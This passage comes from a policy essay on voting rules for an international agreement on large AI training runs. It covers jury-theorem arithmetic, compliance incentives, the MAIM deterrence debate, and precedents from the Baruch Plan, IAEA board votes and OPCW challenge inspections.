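| Votes needed out of 5 | Harmful action, independent states | Harmful action, three states share a source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

A four-to-one vote now represents two sources in favor and one against, so the odds that the action is good are 5.3:1 instead of 149:1. At a ratio of 99:1, all five states would have to agree.

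Adding more voters doesn't solve this. If half of the variance in each state's error came from a source all states shared, such as a flawed safety test, a majority of all 193 UN members would still approve the harmful action about 8 percent of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that there is a basic tension between voters' independence and their competence. For example, a small state with no AI experts would judge better if it read an American or British assessment, but its vote would then add little to the American or British one. Sharing evidence, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, is still worthwhile because the pooled estimate can be better than any vote. But states should not then count their agreement as further confirmation.

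A comment on the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* describes an extreme case in which 90 percent of people take their opinion from one guru. Anything the guru favors then looks like the will of the majority, even if the other 10 percent have studied the question separately and all disagree. The commenter advises people to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that they should form their own views but let the group decide. An AI agreement could work similarly by having several countries test a model separately and record their findings before seeing each other's.

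Pressure can have the same effect as copying. *When Consensus Acquits*, a study of court verdicts, observes that an honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when the verdict is unanimous. If the judges may have been captured, a little dissent therefore makes a guilty verdict more credible. A unanimous vote among states that depend on one country for their chips or defence would deserve some of the same suspicion.

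### Voters who think about when their vote matters

The voting figures so far all assume that states vote according to their own estimates. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied jurors who consider when their vote will make a difference, and found that a unanimity rule can then produce more mistakes of both kinds.

Suppose all five states must approve an action, and all regard approving a harmful one as nine times as bad as refusing a good one. The vote of a state with a negative estimate matters only if the other four approve. If those four are voting on their own estimates, four of the five estimates are positive and the odds that the action is good are 149:1. This exceeds the 9:1 needed to justify approval, so the state should approve as well. But if every state approved regardless of its estimate, the other approvals would give no information about the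 action, and a state would again do better to follow its own estimate.

The equilibrium lies between the two. States with positive estimates always approve, and states with negative estimates approve with some probability s. A state then approves a good action with probability g = a + (1 − a)s and a harmful one with probability b = (1 − a) + as. A state with a negative estimate is indifferent between voting for and against when

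(g/b)⁴ × (1 − a)/a = 9

This gives an s of about 0.21, so states vote against their own evidence about one time in five.

| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Beneficial action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five must approve | 0.3% | 82% |
| All must approve, and states follow their estimates | 0.01% | 42% |
| All must approve, and states vote strategically | 0.4% | 51% |

When states vote strategically, requiring a fifth vote makes both mistakes more common. The rule of four doesn't have this problem at a ratio of 9:1. A state whose vote decides the result knows that three others approve and one objects. Its own estimate then brings the odds to either 149:1, which is above 9:1, or 5.3:1, which is below it, so the state should vote according to its estimate.

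Enlarging the group can make unanimity worse. With twelve strategic states, the harmful action would go ahead 0.7 percent of the time. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the same puzzle, notes that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent defendant never falls to zero, no matter how large the jury is.

Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people under either majority or unanimity rule. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained these individual votes well but explained the groups' decisions less well.

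Unanimity also has defenders. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial to the model. It identified conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. States can also talk before they vote, and a failed vote on a training run could lead to more tests and another vote. But *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reported that Feddersen doubted unanimity encourages discussion as much as some people had thought. For states, the stronger objection is probably that honest voters would block more than half of the beneficial actions under unanimity, as the first table shows.

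### The case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle of conformity might not have given good results in past cases. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds other examples, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from lost promotions to prison, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further.

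Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may simply be easier to remember than failures. In one failure, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Who votes also matters, since Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. And if other pressures have held people back too much in the past, the curse may have offset them by accident, but that is no reason to expect it to do so in every field.

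Some of the historical cases also involve people who did not share a goal with those around them. Schindler, for example, was not correcting an honest mistake by the Nazis about the common good. The examples are good reasons to protect dissent and whistleblowing, including inside AI companies, but they are less relevant to whether one government should be able to impose a risk on the others.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions already contain the problem in many fields. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Most entrepreneurs overestimate their ideas, yet society gains from letting them try. He argues that the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated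 fields and new technologies. Rare disasters leave little data, so estimates depend heavily on each person's model and differ widely. He wrote that future AI would fall into all three groups.

A more awkward objection to a voting agreement concerns motives. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that in dangerous areas such as weapons technology, people acting out of altruism are at most a minor part of the problem. That seems right for states that see AI as a source of military power, but a vote can still help if few states do. Suppose one of the five states expects a private gain large enough to make it support any action with an estimated value above −1. If each state can act alone, the harmful action now goes ahead 75 percent of the time. A majority vote cuts this to 7 percent and a four-vote rule to 0.7 percent. If all five expect the same private gain, a majority approves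 it half of the time, and even the four-vote rule approves it 19 percent of the time.

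## Why a state that loses a vote might comply

Every threshold calculated so far depends on the losing states complying with the vote. A government that badly wants a training run may break its promise, and no court or police force can force it to comply. Other states can only give it a reason to comply, by threatening to withhold the benefits of later cooperation or to sabotage the run.

### The value of staying in

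Suppose, purely as an illustration, that membership of a voting agreement is worth b a year to a state. If the state defies a vote, it gains G once and the other members expel it for good. Let δ be the value today of a benefit worth 1 next year. Expulsion then costs the state

δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb/(1 − δ)

so compliance pays if

G ≤ δb/(1 − δ)

With b = 10 and δ = 0.9, the state should comply unless it would gain more than 90 by defecting. With δ = 0.5, the limit is 10. A government may have a low δ because it is impatient or expects to lose office before the penalty starts to hurt. Secrecy also lowers the limit. If there is a 50% chance that nobody ever discovers the run, the limit at δ = 0.9 falls from 90 to 45.

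In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) based a theory of voting on this kind of condition. In their model, set out at length in a working paper (Maggi and Morelli, 2003), a group of countries faces an endless series of yes-or-no proposals for joint action, such as going to war or adopting a common currency. The action works only if every member takes part. It brings each member a benefit B and costs each either θL (less than B) or θH (more than B). When a proposal comes up, each country learns its own cost, the countries vote, and each then decides whether to take part.

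They choose the voting rule at the start, before they know which proposals they will like. If someone could force the losers to take part, the best threshold would be a share (θH − B)/(θH − θL) of the votes. This is an opponent's loss divided by the sum of that loss and a supporter's gain, so it matches the r/(r + 1) threshold for yes-or-no decisions in Weitzman's model. Without enforcement, a rule that requires q votes must also satisfy

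θH − B ≤ δU(q)/(1 − δ)

The left side is what an outvoted member saves by staying out. U(q), which replaces b, is the average benefit per proposal that a member can expect under the rule.

For example, five countries might each have an independent 80 percent chance of favoring any given project. Each project gives every supporter a net gain of 1 and every opponent a net loss of 1.

| Votes needed out of 5 | Average benefit per country per proposal | Lowest δ at which outvoted countries comply |
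|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.33 | any |

The four-vote rule is slightly harder to sustain than the three-vote rule. An outvoted country still saves 1 by staying out, but it loses less if it is expelled, because the organisation now blocks some worthwhile projects. Only a five-vote rule removes the temptation to stay out, because no country then has to join a project it opposed. Maggi and Morelli prove that, in general, countries should use the threshold that would be best with full enforcement if δ is above a critical value, and unanimity if it is below. A threshold between these two is therefore never the best they can sustain.

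Several things affect the critical level, and most of them look unfavorable for a body that votes only on the largest training runs. Such runs are infrequent, and δ is lower when decisions are further apart. Majority rule is also easier to keep among countries that usually agree, because the organisation does more of what they want and they lose more if they are expelled. Rivals agree less often, so they would find it harder to keep.

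If an organisation handles both sensitive and technical questions, states are more tempted to defect on the sensitive ones, but the penalty for defecting on either is the loss of all future cooperation. For a middle range of δ, it is therefore best to require unanimity on sensitive questions and a majority on technical ones, which is roughly what the European Union does. A defector would also lose more if the body did plenty of useful routine work, such as shared safety testing, than if it only rationed training runs.

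Paying the states that lose a vote can help persuade them to comply. But a member can refuse to pay, and a member that favors a project may vote against it in the hope of compensation. Maggi and Morelli find that payments make majority rule sustainable over a wider range of δ, the weight members place on future payoffs, though only unanimity is sustainable when δ is low enough.

States must also believe that the penalty will be carried out. In the main version of the model, all cooperation ends after a single defection, which hurts the innocent members and gives them a reason not to follow through. Maggi and Morelli suggest expulsion as a more robust alternative, since the remaining members lose little. That seems right when members are interchangeable. But if the defector hosts the leading AI developers, expelling it removes the state that the agreement most needs to cover.

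### Joint action and a ban

In Maggi and Morelli's model, a project fails if any country refuses to take part. Unanimity is easy to sustain in that case because no country has to do anything it voted against. The result reverses for training runs, because a state can defy a ban and carry out the run alone. If every state must approve a run, a state that wants one has to give it up whenever any other state objects, so it is tempted to defect more often than under any lower threshold. The only rule under which a state never has to give up a run it wants is one that lets each government veto a ban on its own runs, and that rule would not restrain any state.

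A veto can block an organization's decision without stopping its members from acting outside it, as happened in NATO's dispute over Libya in March 2011. NATO decides by consensus, and Turkey blocked the alliance's operational planning, partly because it wanted to limit France's ambitions. But a coalition led by France, Britain and the United States had already begun bombing, and Turkey's veto did not stop it.

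Maggi and Morelli also assume that a country gets little benefit from a project it stays out of, as when Britain kept its own currency while others adopted the euro. Restraint in AI is different, because a state outside the agreement would still be safer if others held back. The members could respond to a defection by resuming their own runs, but then they would lose that safety too. They can more selectively withhold access to things like chips, markets and shared research, but these may be worth little to a country that has its own.

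### A lead that lasts

The limit of 90 in the first illustration applies to a one-time gain. If a state expects an AI lead to bring in g every year, starting now, it compares g/(1 − δ) with δb/(1 − δ), and complies only if g ≤ δb. A lead may also make the state harder to punish. The next table keeps b at 10, but its third column shows the case where a defector's lead would reduce its yearly loss from expulsion to 2.

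| δ | Largest one-off gain a state will forgo | The same, if expulsion costs only 2 a year | Largest yearly gain it will forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 198 | 9.9 |

Patience makes a state much more likely to comply when defecting brings a one-time gain. It hardly helps when the gain lasts, because a patient state cares about future gains as much as future penalties. If the lead from defecting both lasts and weakens the punishment, a state with a δ of 0.99 will defect for any gain above 1.98 a year. Later penalties won't deter a state that expects to become immune to them.

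Compliance depends on whether governments believe that defecting could win them a lasting lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country that fully automated AI research could go from a narrow advantage to permanent dominance. They are answering Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt this because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Nobody has observed such a jump, but a belief in it would be enough to undermine a voting agreement. A government that takes seriously the danger of losing control of the resulting system should expect to gain less from defecting, and so has more reason to comply.

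### The rules organisations choose

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) covers 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. It records the voting rule that each organisation's highest body used for ordinary decisions at its founding. Majority rule, which in the paper's classification includes supermajorities, was the most common. The paper's statistical model estimates how much each feature of an organisation changes the odds that it adopts a given voting rule, compared with an organisation of average size that has none of the features listed.

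| Feature | Rule it makes more likely | Increase in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 |
| International security | Unanimity | 48 |
| Economic, but not a bank, fund or commodity body | Unanimity | 36 |
| Regulates a single commodity | Weighted voting | 30 |
| A major power among the founders | Weighted voting | 8 |

Organizations with more founding members are also less likely to require unanimity. With about five founding members and none of these features, the estimated chance of a unanimity rule is roughly 50 percent. It falls to about 25 percent with 15 members and almost to zero above 40, where the chance of majority rule exceeds 90 percent.

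The preference for unanimity in security matters fits Maggi and Morelli's model, which predicts unanimity for sensitive questions. But it's weak support for the model, because governments might insist on a veto simply to keep control, even if they expected everyone to obey. The data also cover only which rules states chose, not whether the losers of votes complied. The model further predicts that an organisation may move from unanimity to majority rule as it grows, but never the other way. The European Union and the international standards body ISO have made that move. However, Blake and Payton find that organisations very rarely change from one type of rule to another, so whatever rule founders choose for AI may have to last.

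Weighted voting is common where an organisation cannot work without certain members. A bank needs its large depositors and a commodity body needs its main producers, so these states can demand extra votes as a condition of joining. Some demand a veto instead. When bauxite producers formed an association, Australia was the only developed country among the founders and feared that the others would outvote it. The other founders accepted a unanimity rule so that Australia would join.

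Maggi and Morelli suggest, without working out the model, that powerful states are harder to punish because they lose less if the organisation breaks up. In that case, they suggest, the best rule might give a veto to those states alone, as the UN Security Council does. An AI agreement would have a similar problem punishing the United States and China. A veto is a reasonable concession in a collective project, but a veto over any AI ban would exempt the states with the most dangerous training runs.

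### Deterrence without a vote

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to renege on a treaty that has no threat of force behind it, but expects fear of sabotage to restrain them. A state that alone had superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that foresaw this would hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and regards it as the default.

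The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, the rival acts first to stop the project, so it doesn't need to prove who did what. They think large data centers are hard to hide or bury, that most AI companies have lax security, and that states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

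Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI work to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which American officials might mistake for a push towards superintelligence. They could also miss a real advance that came from better algorithms instead of more chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. If each side fears a sudden breakthrough and expects the other to strike, both have a reason to strike early.

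It is also hard to decide what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has proposed that the trigger be fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, objects that this leaves almost no time to respond, and that developers can approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because a state is supposed to win the right to inspect its rival's projects by threatening sabotage, but cannot tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

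Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line, since American generals have left unclear which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response and nobody has taken down the US power grid. They accept that poor visibility could lead to conflict, but say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least adds communication and inspections. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the race will happen anyway, but a weaker one to someone proposing an agreement not to race.

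Sabotage might not work well enough in the first place. MIRI points to Stuxnet, a computer worm that physically destroyed centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the two tabletop exercises MIRI cites, sabotage often slowed the American and Chinese projects but never halted them. In the terms of the earlier illustration, a gain worth 300 is still worth 270 after a year's delay if δ is 0.9. A delay has more effect if it lasts longer than the state's lead over its rivals, but this requires the rivals to keep their own projects running.

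*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects deterrence to slow AI development without stopping it permanently, and treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race. But it warns that if developers became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat of missiles would be the only deterrent left.

Some later proposals try to make a lead in advanced AI less valuable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends greater resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival's head start. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both ideas would also help a voting agreement, because a defector has less to gain against a resilient country, which can still punish it afterwards.

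### Using sabotage to enforce a vote

Deterrence and voting can work together. Suppose a forbidden run costs a state 30 and brings a one-off benefit of 300 if it succeeds, and that membership of the agreement is worth 90 in total. The prospect of losing membership would not be enough to deter the state, because it would still be 180 better off after paying for a successful run and being expelled. Sabotage alone would have to succeed 90 percent of the time to make the run unprofitable. If the state faced both sabotage and expulsion, a 60 percent success rate would be enough, provided that the other members also expel a state whose run fails.

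The same arithmetic helps answer an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The objection is that a state loses its project whether it stops or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. With sabotage alone, the only reason not to try is the 30 the state would waste. An agreement adds another reason by giving the state something it keeps only if it stops.

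A vote could also supply the clear trigger that MAIM lacks. "Any run above this size that the members have not approved" is easier to communicate than "a destabilizing project", and inspectors could look for such a run before it began. MIRI likewise favors earlier lines, such as limits on advanced chip production or on how much computing power a country concentrates in data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a sabotage regime that includes retaliation against development that violates agreed norms. The idea of a treaty backed by force is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

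Members would also gain from winning votes. A government would have a reason to ask for approval if it meant that nobody would sabotage the run. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, because wary rivals will not accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them.

Some state would still have to carry out the threat. An attack on an American or Chinese data center could start a war, and the attacker would bear most of that risk while every member shared the benefit. This is another free-rider problem, since each state might wait for another to act. Small states could vote to forbid a run but would depend on a great power to enforce the result. The agreement would also need to address legal exits such as a withdrawal clause, since a state could leave and then start its run. Chips that need other states' permission to operate would avoid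 some of these problems by making the run itself difficult.

States that vote against a successful proposal have to comply with it too. If the members approved an American training run over China's objection, China would refrain from sabotaging it only if the agreement were worth more to China than stopping the run. Otherwise China would have a veto over American runs in practice, whatever threshold the treaty set, and the United States could have the same veto over Chinese runs.

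## Votes in nuclear and chemical arms control

In 1946 the United States asked the other great powers to give up their veto over punishing any state that broke an agreement on atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused. The agencies that governments later set up for nuclear and chemical weapons can vote to inspect or condemn a state, but they mostly depend on others to punish it. Their records are a useful precedent for votes on dangerous AI projects because AI, like nuclear and chemical technology, is dual-use and governments treat it as a matter of national security.

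### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The commission's 12 member states had to find a way to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. Cheating would also have been easier to spot, because any dangerous plant run by someone else would be illegal and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended. Baruch called such a plant an "unambiguous danger signal" in his speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

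Most of this came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists had finished three months earlier. They deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch insisted on adding it.

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia, which took over the Soviet seat) can veto a decision to impose sanctions or authorise force. The default is therefore no punishment, and a permanent member can always protect itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the commission. He wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. His main argument was that penalties had to come quickly, because he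 estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's main recommendations by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The commission could not put the plan into effect itself and could only send the report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

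The two sides were closer on voting than the argument over the veto suggested. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, accepted that inspection bodies should make decisions by majority where appropriate. He rejected majority decisions on punishment, which he said would undermine the unanimity of the great powers and contradict the UN Charter. In a cable sent that evening, the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) listed two more of his objections, that the report did not place the control system specifically under the Security Council and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first.

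The order of the steps was at least as hard to settle as the veto. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a control system was working and penalties were in place. The Soviet government wanted a ban first and controls later. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that others were complying, at a time when it saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe. A country with a lead in AI could face the same dispute. It would want inspections working before it stopped its training runs, and its rivals would suspect it of using the delay to get further ahead.

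The commission would also have voted on how quickly the United States gave up its advantage, because the report let the commission decide when each stage was complete. Ten of the commission's 12 members had just sided with the United States, so even a four-fifths threshold would not have protected the Soviet Union. In Maggi and Morelli's model, countries agree to a voting rule because they don't yet know which votes they will lose, but the Soviet government could already predict this fairly well.

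A different voting rule would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Documents it describes show that Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for international inspection in November 1946, after Americans criticized the Soviet position for not addressing control. He risked little by making this concession if he expected no agreement. The United States did not compromise much either. Its officials disagreed about the veto, but they never considered concessions on the rest of the plan, according to the Department of Energy's history.

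The veto may also have mattered less than both sides claimed. The commission's report noted that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence under the Charter, which they could exercise without the Council's permission. More importantly, forcing a great power to give up atomic weapons would probably have meant war however the Council voted.

In June 1948 the Security Council voted on an American resolution to approve the plan. Nine of the 11 members voted for it, but the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against, and the Soviet veto defeated it, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Uses The Veto Again* (1948). The 82 percent in favor would have been enough under Weitzman's three-quarters rule. Philip Jessup, the deputy American representative, had told the Council that the Soviet government rejected the plan as an infringement of national sovereignty, not because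 it was ineffective, according to the U.S. State Department (1948). The votes did not stop either country from building atomic bombs, and in September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded its first.

A small Italian nonprofit, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, now wants the United States and China to lead a binding AI treaty. In *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, its director, Rufo Guerreschi, proposed a treaty-writing assembly with votes initially weighted by population and GDP. In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the governance we need for AI?*, he suggested that the assembly's charter become binding once 65 percent of the participating states had ratified it.

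### The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The system that governments eventually built looks more like a Soviet proposal of 1947. Writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), a former adviser to the French delegation compared that proposal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the current system, states own and run their nuclear plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material to weapons. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

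The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. It needs a two-thirds majority to approve the budget, appoint the agency's director general or reopen a proposal it has rejected. Most other decisions need only a simple majority, including a finding that a state has broken its inspection agreement. The board can add other kinds of decision to the two-thirds list by simple majority.

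Approving a budget takes more votes than accusing a state of hiding nuclear work. Members have to pay for the budget, while a finding of non-compliance obliges them to do little. Governments seem more willing to accept majority votes when being outvoted would do them little harm.

Abstentions and absences don't count in these majorities. The table gives the results of five important votes.

| Decision by the board | For | Against | Abstained | What the Security Council did |
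|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003: reports North Korea | 31 | 0 | 2 | Adopted no resolution until July 2006 |
| September 2005: finds Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Nothing, as the board had not yet reported Iran |
| February 2006: reports Iran | 27 | 3 | 5 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| June 2011: finds Syria in non-compliance and reports it | 17 | 6 | 11 | Nothing |
| June 2025: finds Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Earlier sanctions returned in September 2025 |

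If the board had needed two thirds of all its members, or 24 votes, the resolutions of 2005, 2011 and 2025 would have failed. Fewer than half the members voted for the 2011 resolution. Many governments apparently preferred to let a resolution pass without supporting it. A rule for AI that counted abstentions as votes against would force them to choose, but would also let them stop a decision without openly opposing it.

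The number of votes on the IAEA board was a poor guide to whether the Security Council would act. Almost every board member supported the 2003 resolution on North Korea, which had just announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China and Russia did not want sanctions. The Council acted only after North Korea tested missiles in 2006. Russia and China voted against the board's resolution on Syria, and the Council took no action. However, both voted to report Iran in February 2006 and later supported several rounds of sanctions.

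After the board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, Iran ended its voluntary cooperation with wider inspections and resumed enriching uranium. The Council told it to stop and began imposing sanctions later that year, but Iran continued. It agreed to temporary limits in 2013 and a longer agreement in 2015, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The sanctions probably helped bring about both agreements, but the second came ten years after the board's first finding and let Iran continue some enrichment.

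The June 2025 vote, in which the board condemned Iran for not cooperating enough with inspectors, had even less chance to work. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the vote probably did not cause it. In July, after American strikes as well, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors then had less access than before the vote, though the war was probably a larger cause of this than the vote was.

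The sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under a procedure known as "snapback". When the Council endorsed the 2015 agreement, it lifted its sanctions but allowed any party to the agreement to complain of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual default, and Russia could not protect Iran with a veto because vetoing the resolution would only help to bring the sanctions back.

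Britain, France and Germany complained about Iran in August 2025. A Security Council resolution to keep UN sanctions lifted received four votes out of 15, when it needed nine, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China had accepted this snapback procedure in 2015 but refused to recognise the result, which weakened the sanctions in practice.

Snapback solved part of Baruch's problem while letting every great power keep its veto. It worked only because the Council had already agreed on penalties and then suspended them. An AI agreement could work similarly. For example, its members could lift their chip export controls for a country that joined, and the controls would return after a complaint unless the members voted to keep them lifted.

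### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes it difficult to stop an inspection. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member that suspects another of violating the convention can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in that state's territory. The request goes to the director general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and its Executive Council at the same time. The director general checks that the request meets the formal requirements, begins preparing the inspection, and must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the team arrives.

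The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a vote of three quarters of all its members, within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote, and the Council's discussions must not delay the inspectors.

The Council has 41 members, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, 31 of the remaining 39 must vote against it. Nine of those 39 can therefore keep the inspection going by supporting it, abstaining or being absent. Governments also have very little time to send instructions to their delegates, so stopping an inspection would be very hard.

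The convention also gives the accused state some protection. That state can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, refuse to admit the accuser's observer, and propose alternatives to full access. The inspection can last no more than 84 hours. If the Council later decides that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, even though several have accused others of violations. Cuba, for instance, accused the United States of breaking the convention at its base in Guantanamo Bay. One reason for not requesting an inspection may be that the accuser has to provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. A guilty state might also move the evidence before inspectors arrive and then claim to have been cleared. The accuser has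 to expect an inspection request in return. None of these problems depends on how many votes it takes to stop an inspection.

Routine inspections, which don't require a government to accuse anyone, have been much more common. In its first seventeen years, the OPCW conducted more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries.

Syria provided the most obvious occasion for a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack in Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets on 14 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions one of the targets they chose. Opponents would very likely have failed to find the 31 Council votes needed to stop such a request. But the Syrian government would have controlled the roads and the sites, and an inspection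 could not have punished Syria. The three governments evidently preferred a quick penalty to another finding of fact.

### Votes over Russia's objection

The Security Council had given a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW a mandate to investigate who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed an extension in November 2017, and the team had to close. Britain then took the question to the conference of all members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no member has a veto and important decisions need two thirds of the votes cast. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objection, to have the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible. In 2020 the new investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017.

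The 2018 vote worked because it instructed the organisation's staff. Syria and Russia could withhold information, but the investigators did not need their cooperation to carry out the decision. Such a vote is easier to enforce than one telling a state to stop doing something. Members of an AI agreement could similarly instruct technical staff to test a released model or publish a finding about an accident, even if the country that developed the model objected.

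Syria then missed a deadline to declare the weapons used in the attacks and any others it still had. In April 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, sit on the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. The votes in favour were 85 percent of those cast, but would have been 64 percent if abstentions had counted, just short of the two thirds required. The treatment of abstentions therefore decided the result, as it did in the IAEA board's 2011 vote on Syria.

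Losing its vote did not persuade President Assad's government to make a full declaration. The penalty was small, since Syria had usually been on the losing side of these votes. Cooperation improved after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and a new government invited inspectors in.

Syria had made a much larger concession in 2013, when it joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The United States had threatened to bomb it after a sarin attack near Damascus, and then agreed on a disarmament plan with Russia. The OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council both endorsed the plan with no votes against. The threat of force and the loss of its main ally's protection on this question seem to explain Syria's concession better than any voting rule. Even then, Syria did not give up everything, as the later attacks showed.

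### The test ban treaty and the opposite default

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs approval before it can begin. The treaty is not in force, largely because of its own voting arrangements. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated by consensus, which allowed India to block the final text in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996).

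A majority of states could adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty without India, but they could not put it into force. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states, including India, have all ratified it, so each of them can block it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An AI treaty with a similar clause could win an overwhelming vote and still never take effect.

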